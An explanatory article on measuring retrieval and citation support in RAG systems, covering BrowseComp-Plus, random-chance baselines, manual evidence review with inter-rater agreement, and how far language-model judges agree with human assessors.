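BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 hard questions with short answers, written to test agents that search the web many times. It came without sources, so nobody could score the searches. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) added a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and two lists of relevant documents for each question.

Given each question and its answer, OpenAI's o3 model first searched the web for pages that supported each clue in the question. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the results. For each clue, they marked the text that justified it. They also decided whether the documents together would let a person answer the whole question. If not, they revised the clues and searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

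The documents that passed this check are the question's *evidence documents*, an average of 6.1 per question. They keep this name whether or not a search finds them, so the term does not mean passages that reached the model. The annotators also marked which evidence documents contain the final answer. These *gold documents* average 2.9 per question. A gold document need not contain the answer string. If the question asks how many publications an author has and the answer is 7, the author's web page can be a gold document because a reader can count the publications listed there.

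Human labels of this kind correct two errors of the string rule, which rejects passages that imply the answer without stating it and accepts passages that contain an unrelated "7". Keeping separate evidence and gold lists also shows which part of the search failed. A system can find documents for the early clues but not the answer, or find the answer but not the documents that confirm it. With the full question as the query, the best retriever Chen and colleagues tested had a recall at 5 of 14.5% on the evidence list and 18.5% on the gold list.

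The annotators judged whether the whole set of evidence documents was sufficient to derive the answer, but later work sometimes treats the gold documents alone as sufficient. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) describes them this way, and relies on them when it attributes a wrong answer to how the model used what it found. If a question describes a person by five characteristics, a gold document can name that person and confirm only one of those characteristics. A model that opened this document and answered wrongly may still have lacked the facts it needed to recognize that person as the answer.

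The lists also apply to whole documents, which average more than 5,000 words, and *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) points out that they cannot be applied directly to passages. In the main experiments, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document has the answer there, so a search could count as successful even if the model received no text containing the answer.

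Documents not on the evidence list count as irrelevant, as in most retrieval tests. When Chen and colleagues added millions of web pages to the collection, the best retriever's recall at 5 fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new pages may have been useful but unjudged. However, the accuracy of an agent that used this retriever also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, which suggests that many of the new pages were distractions.

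### Scoring what the search returned or what the model received

Two experiments by Pagadala and colleagues on BrowseComp-Plus show that a better identifier score can make little difference. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised gold-document recall by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points (interval −5.0 to 6.0). In the other experiment, they placed a gold page at the top of the agent's first search results. This guaranteed a hit at 1, but the agents often didn't open the page and so saw only its title and a short preview.

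One remedy is to apply the passage match to the text in the model's input. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this on 500 HotpotQA questions, with a tight limit on the input text. The presence of the answer string in the input correlated with answer F1 at 0.50, compared with 0.31 for recall at 5 on the returned documents. The share of gold documents with at least one snippet in the input correlated at only 0.33, so moving the identifier check to the model's input made little difference by itself. The larger gain came from checking for the answer string, probably because a snippet from the right document may leave out the sentence that matters. Part of the 0.50 correlation is built in, since F1 is higher when the model produces the same string that the passage match checks for.

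### What a random search would score

A high hit rate can reflect a small collection instead of a good search. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, give the exact chance level. If a collection has *N* passages, *R* of them pass the rule, and a program picks *k* at random, the probability of at least one hit is

P(random hit) = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* picks miss.

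JAMN Bot's collection has ten passages, and the search always returns six. A random choice of six would include at least one supporting passage 60% of the time if the collection has one, 87% if it has two and 97% if it has three. Farinas and colleagues averaged these chances over their 36 questions and compared the average with the real search's results. They also reported the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting passage.

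| Measure | JAMN Bot's search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Hit at 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Hit at 3 | 0.889 | 0.438 |
| Hit at 6 | 0.889 | 0.732 |
| Recall at 6 | 0.875 | 0.600 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.773 | 0.343 |

The search returned a supporting passage in its top six results (hit at 6) for 32 questions, compared with about 26 for a random search. It ranked a supporting passage first (hit at 1) for 24 questions, compared with 6 for a random search. The top-1 rule therefore gives much clearer evidence that the search works, although it understated what the model received. On adversarial and out-of-scope questions, hit at 6 was 0.500, below the random level of 0.692, but there were too few of these questions to conclude much.

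Three people independently produced the labels behind these figures. Each saw all ten passages in a fixed order, without ranks or scores that could influence their choices. Their agreement was 0.553 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper calls this substantial, but it leaves real doubt about which passages support some of the answers, and therefore about the hit rates.

Repantis and colleagues score a search against chance by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its hit rate and that of a random search. Each additional bit means that this ratio doubles. JAMN Bot's search scores 2.0 bits for hit at 1, 1.0 for hit at 3 and 0.3 for hit at 6. Chance can also produce high hit rates in large collections if many documents count as relevant. In a test with 11,314 newsgroup messages, any message from the same group as the query counted as relevant, which gave about 572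 per query. Two retrievers had hit rates above 99% at *k* = 100, but a random search would have done about as well, so both scored 0.01 bits.

However, the logarithm can make important differences look small. On a collection of 8.84 million web passages with *k* = 1,000, BM25 had a recall of 85.7% and the newer retriever SimLM had 98.7%. Their scores differ by only 0.2 bits because both are far better than chance, yet BM25 missed about eleven times as many relevant passages. Reporting the observed rate next to the random rate avoids this problem.

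String matching needs its own baseline, because *R* is then the number of passages that contain the string. In the bridge collection, 20 passages picked at random from the 1,000 would include at least one of the two gold passages about 4% of the time, but would include the string "1931" about 56% of the time.

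## Manual review of the evidence

In manual evidence review, people read the question, the evidence and the answer, and decide whether the answer is correct and whether the evidence supports it. Neither an answer match nor a passage match checks for this support, because neither compares the model's answer with the retrieved passages. A reviewer can accept "Nineteen thirty-one" as an answer, reject the flood record as evidence for it, and credit a passage that puts the bridge's opening three years after 1928. But reviewers are slow and make mistakes, so the results depend heavily on how a project organizes the review.

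### What the reviewers read

Manual review requires a log of the exact text the model received. Farinas and colleagues log the retrieved passages, their similarity scores and the response for every query. That is enough for JAMN Bot, which builds its input from all six retrieved passages. A system that drops or shortens passages after the search must also save the final input. Otherwise, a reviewer may wrongly assume that the model received a passage.

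Long answers need splitting, because the evidence may support one part and not another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable by Construction* for 14 models that answered 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attached verbatim quotes to their claims. A program removed the citation markers, split each answer into sentences and dropped fragments shorter than 15 characters. A language model then picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. Each claim was judged to be fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted by the quotes.

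A quote that supports only part of a claim is easy to mistake for full support. One model wrote that a patient should be told about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time. Other claims overstated the strength of a guideline's recommendation or extended it to more patients than the guideline covered.

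Suppose the evidence for the bridge question consists of two passages: "The Tarn Street Bridge opened to traffic in 1931" and "Work on the Tarn Street Bridge began in 1928, and it opened three years later." The model's answer is "The bridge, the first on the street, opened in the autumn of 1931, after work began in 1927." A reviewer could split and label this answer as follows.

| Claim | Support | Correct | Reason |
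|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | supported | yes | One passage states the year and the other implies it. |
| It opened in the autumn. | not supported | yes | Neither passage gives a season, but a newspaper of October 1931 reports the opening. |
| Work began in 1927. | contradicted | no | The second passage gives 1928, and so do the council's records. |
| It was the first bridge on the street. | not supported | undecided | The passages do not mention earlier bridges, and the reviewer found no other source. |

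The question was only about the year, so a project could reasonably pass this answer based on its first claim and report the other claims separately. If every claim had to pass, the answer would fail. The project should choose between these rules before the review starts, because the choice can change the score more than any disagreement between reviewers.

Reviewers also need to know which passages count as evidence. A model judge found that the quotes attached to Claude Opus 5's claims fully supported only 37.1% of them. When the judge then searched the guideline sections in Claude's input for the missing points, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. The second figure is closer to a measure of support, since the evidence includes every retrieved passage in the input, but a clinician who reads only the quotes needs the first.

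### The order of the judgments

The reviewer should judge support first, with the reference answer and the automatic score hidden. A reviewer who knows that the expected answer is 1931 may simply look for "1931" in the passages, which a passage match already does without a reviewer. The reviewer then judges correctness, using the reference answer and any outside sources, and sees the automatic score only after saving both verdicts. Changing a fail to a pass is an upward correction, and changing a pass to a fail is a downward correction.

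Some projects show reviewers the automatic verdict. For *LazyMem* (2026), a system that gives AI agents a long-term memory, three experts checked all of a model judge's verdicts on two test sets. They saw the judge's decision along with the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and the majority decided. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes an experiment in which TREC reviewers worked both from scratch and by editing a model's labels.

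Some cases remain undecided after careful reading, and the published counts should list them separately. Counting them as fails gives the lowest possible score, and counting them as passes gives the highest. If the two scores are far apart, the review has not settled the question. A finding that support is absent is a definite result, not an undecided case. For example, after the annotators of JAMN Bot's passages settled their disagreements, they concluded that the collection had no supporting passage for three of the questions.

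### Two reviewers, an adjudicator and Cohen's kappa

Two people should review each answer independently, and a third should settle their disagreements, as in the 2023 study by Kamalloo and colleagues. Written rules rarely cover every case, so a pilot helps. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, first reviewed a random sample of 100 groups of items and resolved the disputed ones one at a time. The pilot settled, among other things, how to judge whether a set of memories supports an answer. When a case was ambiguous, the annotators and authors read the original dialogue together before deciding.

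Such discussion among reviewers makes the rules clearer, but verdicts reached together are not independent. A project should therefore calculate agreement from the verdicts reviewers saved before they talked.

The simple rate of agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

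Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree. The chance level *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

Two of the researchers on the clinical study independently labeled whether each of 70 claims was supported, without seeing the model judge's verdicts. The table shows how their labels compare.

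| | Annotator 2: full | Annotator 2: partial | Annotator 2: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: full | 33 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| Annotator 1: partial | 2 | 25 | 1 | 28 |
| Annotator 1: neither | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 27 | 7 | 70 |

They agreed on 33 + 25 + 6 = 64 claims, so *p*ₒ = 64/70 = 0.914. The chance level comes from the totals:

*p*ₑ = (34 × 36 + 28 × 27 + 8 × 7) / 70² = 2,036 / 4,900 = 0.416.

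Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416) = 0.853, which is high.

Zhang and colleagues chose 30 claims that the model judge had labelled fully supported, 30 it had labelled partially supported and 10 it had put in neither group, so no label dominated and chance agreement was lower. If there had been only two labels and both annotators had called 95% of the claims supported, chance agreement would have been 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and the same 91.4% agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.10. If both annotators had given every claim the same label, *p*ₑ would have been 1 and kappa would have been undefined.

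Agreement can also change from one set of answers to the next, so a high kappa or alpha for one system's answers can't be assumed to hold for another's. Three raters scored JAMN Bot's answers from 0 to 2, once for support and once for correctness. All three gave the same score for support on 89.7% of answers, but for correctness on only 55.8%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.894 for support and 0.687 for correctness. The gap almost disappeared when the raters scored answers from a full-precision version of the same language model, with an alpha of 0.661 for support and 0.643 for correctness.

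### The ARPM study: 50 questions at two noise levels

ARPM is a memory system for long conversations with a language model. It keeps documents and past dialogue in separate stores, searches them with vectors and BM25, and reranks the results partly by age. It puts the retrieved passages into the model's input in chronological order, and the model writes a short analysis of them before it answers. In a study from May 2026, ARPM's developers found that manual review nearly doubled the system's score.

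They asked the same 50 questions under two conditions. The ratio of valid knowledge to irrelevant text in the document store was 1:5 in the low-noise condition and 1:200 or more in the high-noise condition. The system retrieved three passages from each store.

The developers calculated two running scores, one from the automatic rule and one from review. After *r* questions, or rounds, these are

Automatic accuracy(*r*) = (1/*r*) × Σ AutoCorrectᵢ,

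Manual accuracy(*r*) = (1/*r*) × Σ FinalCorrectᵢ,

where each sum runs from *i* = 1 to *r*. AutoCorrectᵢ is 1 if the automatic rule passes round *i*, and 0 otherwise. FinalCorrectᵢ is 1 only if the evidence in the model's input supports the answer and the answer is correct. If either condition fails, it is 0. After the last round, *r* is 50 and each formula gives the ordinary share of passes.

| | Low noise (1:5) | High noise (1:200+) |
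|---|---|---|
| Rounds that the rule passed | 27 (54%) | 22 (44%) |
| Upward corrections | 23 | 18 |
| Downward corrections | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds that passed review | 50 (100%) | 40 (80%) |
| Rounds failed or still pending | 0 | 10 |

If the review was right, the rule identified 27 of the 50 good rounds at low noise (a sensitivity of 54%) and 22 of the 40 at high noise (55%).

A rule that misses good rounds also understates differences between conditions. When a rule passes no bad rounds, its score equals its sensitivity multiplied by the true share of good rounds. That gives 0.54 × 1.00 = 0.54 at low noise and 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 at high noise. The score therefore fell by 10 points under the rule and by 20 under review. The proportional fall was about the same, 19% under the rule and 20% under review, because the sensitivity hardly changed. With so few rounds, the two sensitivities may be similar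 by chance, as their 95% confidence intervals are about 40% to 67% at low noise and 40% to 69% at high noise.

The smaller difference in the automatic score could have hidden the effect of noise. All 50 questions passed manual review at low noise, and ten of them did not pass at high noise. If noise had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all ten going the same way would be 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. The automatic score fell by only five rounds. Even if no other rounds changed, the corresponding probability is 2/32, or about 6%, which most researchers would not treat as clear evidence. Both calculations assume that the rounds are independent, which is doubtful because the system stores each exchange and can retrieve it later.

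The ten open rounds could also overturn the comparison. The study's table lists all ten as pending further review, but according to its text, reviewers eventually failed some. In these rounds, the supporting text was too indirect, the passages had only weak clues, or the reviewers could not establish that the evidence supported the answer. The formula counts all ten as 0, so 80% is the lowest possible manual score. If five later passed, the manual score would fall by 10 points, the same as the automatic score. If all ten passed, the manual score would not fall, and the drop in the automatic score would come entirely from the rule's lower sensitivity at high noise.

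### Whether the rule underestimated the use of evidence

ARPM's developers conclude that the automatic rule underestimated how well the model used its evidence. Their criterion doesn't test this, because it requires only that the input contain supporting evidence and that the answer be correct. Both conditions can hold when the model ignores the passages and answers from its training. Adding noise to the store doesn't show whether the model used the passages, because the supporting passage can still reach the input unchanged.

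A separate experiment in the study comes closer to testing whether the model used the evidence. When the developers turned off the search of past dialogue, accuracy fell from 100% to 66.7%, so some answers did depend on retrieved dialogue. But because the experiment turned off search for the whole store of dialogue, it does not show whether the model used the evidence in the 41 rounds whose scores manual review corrected upward.

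The developers also say that the model's written analysis helps it find support among the passages. The review cannot confirm this, because the model was supposed to write an analysis in both conditions. In the experiment that switched off parts of the system, the developers tested the dialogue search, BM25 and the reranking by age, but they report no run with only the analysis switched off.

The study also barely describes the automatic rule, which is a more basic problem. It says that the rule checked whether the supporting evidence could be directly identified as valid, and it contrasts manual review with mechanical matching of the top-ranked passage. The rule may therefore have matched only that passage. If so, it failed rounds in which the supporting passage ranked lower but still reached the model, as happened with eight of JAMN Bot's 36 questions. Checking all six passages would fix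 many such errors without human review. If the rule instead failed because the answer was worded differently in the passages, checking more of them would help little. Counting the 41 corrections by cause would distinguish these explanations.

The figures of 54% and 55% measure how often the rule passed rounds that met the reviewers' criterion. If the rule was designed only to check the ranking of passages, part of the gap arises because the rule and the criterion measured different things, not because of scoring errors.

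The developers anticipate the objection that review relaxed the standard, and reply that it was stricter than the rule because it required evidence in the input, direct support for the answer and a correct answer. This is a fair defense of the criterion, since these requirements matter more to a user than a passage's rank. But a stricter test would have passed only some of the rounds that the rule passed, and the review passed all 49 of them and 41 more. The review was different rather than stricter overall, because its requirements were tighter for the answer and probably looser for the passage's rank or wording. The ten open rounds show that the reviewers were unwilling to pass everything.

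The lack of downward corrections is plausible for a strict rule, since exact match also produces few false passes. But with only 49 automatic passes, the review could have found no false passes even if their true rate were as high as about 6%. A review that looked only at failures would also find none, so it matters how closely the reviewers examined the passes. In the *LazyMem* audit, corrections raised some answers' scores and lowered others. On one test set, the model judge's wrong passes and wrong fails roughly balanced, and correcting them changed each method's score by between −2 and +4 points. On the other, nearly all the errors were wrong fails, and correcting them raised scores by 4.14 to 11.15 points. The corrections also changed the order of some pairs of methods.

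The ARPM study does not report agreement between reviewers on the 50 questions. It describes anonymized review for another experiment, in which the system switched between language models, and lists double-blind review by several people as future work. A second reviewer might not have been enough for the low-noise condition. If both reviewers passed all 50 rounds, kappa would be undefined, and their scores would not show whether they had checked carefully or passed everything without much thought. Mixing in some answers paired with evidence from other questions would have shown whether the reviewers could detect missing support.

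In 41 rounds that the automatic rule marked as failures, reviewers judged that the answer was correct and that the model had received evidence for it. This is a good reason to inspect the rule before changing the search. We are less certain how far the true score exceeds the automatic one, because that depends on human judgments that have not been replicated.

### Errors that reviewers make

A label on the screen can influence a reviewer's verdict, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it in an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about vaccines, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when annotators worked without seeing the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when other annotators saw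 them, depending on how the screen presented them.

These shared suggestions made GPT-4 look much better. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1, calculated over themes instead of words, of 0.47 against the labels of people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had. Some of the increase may have come from good suggestions that people would otherwise have missed. But one theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19, enough to change what a reader would conclude about the conversations.

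Anchoring also increases agreement between reviewers. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked unaided, and 38% when they saw the suggestions highlighted in advance. A high kappa between reviewers who saw the same automatic label may therefore reflect the label's influence. The effect is probably weaker for judgments of support, which usually leave less room for interpretation than the themes of a conversation. It could still sway borderline judgments, including those about indirect support like the kind that left some ARPM rounds open.

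Reviewers also miss errors when the evidence is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each came with a value for a particular year and category, supposedly from an AI, and participants decided whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. The table gives the share of them that participants caught.

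| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled value, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category in the same table | about 77% |
| Value that broke the definitions at the bottom of the screen | 31% |

The second kind of error resembles a spurious passage match, because the number appears in the passage but answers a different question. About 23% of people missed it. If two reviewers missed such errors independently, both would miss about 5% of them. For errors that reviewers needed the definitions to catch, the same calculation gives about 48%, and the share is probably higher in practice because people tend to misunderstand the same rule in the same way. A second reviewer therefore helps most with slips of attention, while better instructions and practice cases are needed to correct misunderstood rules.

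The design of the form also affects reviewers' decisions. Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one rejected fewer values. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer good values, so their overall accuracy was no worse. In evidence review, a form that requires an explanation only for fails would probably raise scores in the same way. Requiring reviewers to enter the supporting words for a pass and the missing or conflicting detail for a fail would make the effort more equal. Beck and colleagues also found that people with favorable views of AI missed more errors, and that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

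Asking for the supporting words can also help stop reviewers from filling gaps in the evidence with what they already know. Someone who knows that the bridge opened in 1931 can read the flood record and feel that it confirms the date. The closest evidence comes from people who wrote answers, not from reviewers. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, gave writers 20 passages per topic and collected 903 answers. The writers rated their use of prior knowledge at the lowest point of a five-point scale for 66% of the answers, so they reported at least some use for about a third, although they generally rated their knowledge of the topics as low. Experts are better at judging correctness but may find it harder to set aside what they know. A project could therefore have an expert judge correctness and someone else judge support.

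Comparing an answer with its sources also takes time. When Gienapp and colleagues hired 420 people to compare pairs of answers, they left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because judging these requires comparing the texts in detail. Even for the easier questions about style and coverage, they rejected any questionnaire of 15 pairs completed in less than ten minutes and had other people repeat it. A minimum time catches people who skip the reading, but not those who read carefully at first and then tire.

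There is little direct evidence on reviewer fatigue. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the remaining seven. They may have sped up because they were tired or because they had learned the task. The first three tables were also always the same ones, so they may have taken longer to check. Ten tables is also a short session. A longer review could test for fatigue by giving each reviewer the answers in a different random order and repeating some early answers near the end. If reviewers catch fewer unsupported claims the second time, the sessions are too long.

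## Language models as judges of support

Manual review is slow. At TREC in 2024, people labeled 10,907 pairs of answer sentences and cited passages, but the budget covered only the first citation of each sentence. Many projects therefore use a model judge, a language model asked to decide whether an answer is correct or whether a passage supports a claim. Unlike a passage match, a model judge can reject a passage that contains the answer "1931" but is about an unrelated flood. Its verdicts are still automatic scores, and they can be too lenient or too strict.

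### What the judge receives and returns

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, the judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its prompt contained one answer sentence, the first passage that the sentence cited, and a short rubric. The rubric warned that fluent answers can contain slight inaccuracies, and it suggested the test of putting "according to the citation" before the sentence. GPT-4o replied with one of three labels and no explanation:

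- **Full support:** the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information, but the rest is missing.
- **No support:** the passage supports no part of the sentence.

This labeling scheme has no separate label for a passage that contradicts the sentence. The judge in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues had a fourth label for contradictions. It also received the question, and its final verdict was the majority verdict from three runs.

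The judge's input affects its verdicts. A sentence such as "It opened in 1931" is unclear without the sentence before it. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) checked claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with citations to YouTube videos. They gave their judges the text around each claim, with instructions to use it only to work out what words like "it" referred to.

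Missing evidence can make a supported claim look unsupported. The judges in the video audit worked from a transcript, title, description and upload date, so they missed anything shown only on screen. The researchers later gave one judge the videos for 997 claims, about half of which had been marked unsupported. About 125 of the claims marked unsupported, or a quarter, then counted as supported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that giving the judge only the opening of each passage inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

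### Weighted citation precision and recall

TREC turns the labels into numbers. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. A sentence without a citation automatically gets 0. If an answer has *n* sentences, *m* of them have a citation, and *s*ᵢ is the weight for sentence *i*, then

Weighted precision = (Σ *s*ᵢ) / *m*,

Weighted recall = (Σ *s*ᵢ) / *n*.

The table applies this to a three-sentence answer about the Tarn Street Bridge.

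| Sentence | First citation | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Street Bridge opened in the autumn of 1931. | Town history, which gives only the year | partial support | 0.5 |
| Work on it began in 1928. | Passage on the bridge's construction | full support | 1 |
| It was the first bridge on the street. | none | no support | 0 |

Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. If the system added a citation to the flood record after the third sentence, precision would fall to 0.50 and recall would stay at 0.50. A system can therefore raise its precision by citing only when support is easy to find. This doesn't raise recall, because recall equals precision multiplied by the share of sentences that have a citation.

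The choice between precision and recall can change a ranking. In the 2025 results based on human labels, one run (a set of answers that a team submits) had a precision of 0.514 and a recall of 0.307. Another had 0.487 on both. The first run is better by precision but much worse by recall.

Precision is meant to penalize unnecessary citations, but it can't do this fully when the judge is given only the first one, because a useless second citation doesn't lower the score. This shortcut also underrates a sentence that combines facts from two passages, since the first passage alone can at best partially support it.

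### GPT-4o and human judges at TREC 2024

The 2024 comparison covered 45 submissions on 36 topics drawn from real web searches that needed long answers. For 22 topics, people labeled 6,742 pairs from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 pairs and could keep or change it.

People and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of pairs in the first condition and 72% in the second. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33 and 0.57, calculated from the published totals. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome, and some of its cells are calculated from the same totals.

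| Outcome | Labeled from scratch | GPT-4o's label edited |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o chose partial support, the person chose none | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o chose full support, the person chose partial | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o chose full support, the person chose none | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o chose a lower label than the person | 13.2 | 7.8 |

When people labeled the pairs from scratch, GPT-4o was more lenient than they were in 70% of the disagreements. It agreed with them on only about 40% of the pairs they considered unsupported. Its labels give an average score of 0.64 over all pairs, compared with 0.53 for the human labels.

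The higher agreement in the second condition probably reflects some anchoring. Most of the change involved borderline labels. Cases in which GPT-4o chose partial support and the person chose none fell by almost half, but cases in which GPT-4o chose full support and the person chose none did not fall. This pattern would be expected if people kept the suggested label when they were unsure and overruled it when it seemed plainly wrong.

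However, the two conditions used different topics, and the 14 edited topics may have been easier. Seeing a label can also improve a reader's verdict, because the reader may go back to the passage and find something they missed. To separate these effects, both groups of people would have to judge the same pairs.

Some of GPT-4o's apparent leniency may come from human error. The researchers sampled 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original human labels, and another person labeled them from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original labels 31% of the time in the first condition, compared with 52% and 37% in the second.

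If this third person was always right, and the original labels were right whenever they matched GPT-4o's, then GPT-4o was right on about 78% of the pairs labeled from scratch and the original annotators on about 70%. Either assumption could be wrong. The third person labeled half of the disputed pairs as full support, whereas the original annotators had labeled 47% of them as no support, so they may have applied different standards. Llama 3.1, a second model judge, also agreed with GPT-4o more than with the original annotators, but this is weak evidence because both models chose partial support for about half of the disputed pairs.

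The researchers found clear mistakes by both people and GPT-4o. People sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One person chose "no support" for a sentence about two singers who were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of an answer sentence, or chose partial support for a passage that shared only the sentence's theme. In one case, it failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

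These errors had less effect on the ranking of systems. Kendall's τ between the human and GPT-4o rankings of runs was above 0.79 for both metrics in both conditions.

### What the 2025 track added

The 2025 track used longer questions and a different judge, GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model and the human assessors each labeled answers to 17 questions. Upadhyay and colleagues again found that the two sets of labels ranked the runs similarly, and they call the model a reliable surrogate for people in ranking runs.

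The published scores also show that the model was more lenient for nearly every run, though the amount varied widely. The table gives the weighted recall of four runs.

| Run | Human assessors | GPT-OSS 120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 0.778 | 0.822 | 0.044 |
| gpt41 | 0.545 | 0.602 | 0.057 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.484 | 0.793 | 0.309 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.412 | 0.680 | 0.268 |

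The nugget-generation run leads lg_nt_q4d12l3_c by 29 points under human labels but by only three under the model's. Of the other two runs, gpt41 is ahead by 13 points under human labels and behind by 8 under the model's. These discrepancies are among the largest, but they show that a judge can have a high correlation over more than 50 runs and still be unreliable for comparing two of them.

The run no-llm-refined had the best support score under both kinds of labels, but the lowest content score among the 20 runs whose content was scored by people. Its answers fully covered only 6% of the points that the assessors considered vital. The support labels depend only on how well a passage supports a sentence, so an answer can score well by repeating its sources accurately without answering the user's question.

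### Lenient and strict judges

A smaller study, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), found the same leniency in reports on scientific questions. It examined ScholarQA-CS2, which tests systems that search the literature and write long reports. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts claims from a report and decides whether the cited excerpts fully support each one. Citation recall is the share of claims with full support, so unlike the TREC metric, it gives no credit for partial support.

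Hwang and colleagues first let experts pick the claims they considered central to a report. The experts and the judge often chose different claims, so their scores were hard to compare. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with the judge on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the claims (95% confidence interval about 58% to 78%). They agreed 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported its claim.

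In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 of 25 disputed claims, the judge found full support and the researcher did not. The errors therefore did not cancel out, and the judge's share of fully supported claims would be about 21 points higher than the researchers'.

When Hwang and colleagues left out claims from Elicit, an AI research assistant, agreement rose to 75% on full support and to 81% on single citations. The researchers who judged the claims had often found Elicit's confusing, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. This is plausible, but a rise of six points in such a small sample could be due to chance. Users of the system would also have to read those claims, and a judge that finds full support for a claim that experts can't interpret is probably too lenient. The study does not report how often two researchers agreed on the same claim,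 so some of the disagreements may be due to the researchers' errors.

Other judges are too strict. Goo and colleagues tested five automatic judges on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages from SciFact. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.46, so it rejected more than half of the claims that people considered supported, and a specificity of 0.92. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations, was more lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54. The DeBERTa-NLI classifier was the strictest, with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.97.

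GPT-4o was lenient at TREC and strict on SciFact. Leniency seems to depend on the prompt, the texts and the human judges' standard as well as the model, so a correction measured on one task may make scores worse on another.

The choice of judge can also affect results more than the differences a study sets out to measure. When Goo and colleagues applied their five judges to the same answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. In the video audit, GPT-5.2 rejected between 12.2% and 18.7% of claims, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected between 3.7% and 6.5%. Most of the claims GPT-5.2 rejected were labeled overstated, whereas the other two mostly rejected claims containing details they could not find in the evidence. Much of the gap thus comes from differences in how much exaggeration the judges accept in a supported claim,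 and a rubric could set that limit in advance.

### Why some studies report high agreement

Two studies with newer judges report much better agreement with people.

| Study | Judge | What the judge compared | Pairs that people labeled | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2024 | GPT-4o | a sentence and one passage | 6,742, from 22 topics | 56% on three labels |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | a claim and excerpts from its sources | 80, assigned at random | 69% on two labels |
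| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | a claim and a video's transcript and description | 102 and 101, balanced by one judge's verdicts | 80% to 95% on two labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | a claim and short quotes | 70, selected by the judge's verdicts | kappa of 0.86 and 0.81 on three labels |

The number of labels explains part of the difference. If partial support and no support count as one label, agreement at TREC rises from 56% to 74%. That is close to the result in Hwang and colleagues' study but still well below most of the figures for the video audit.

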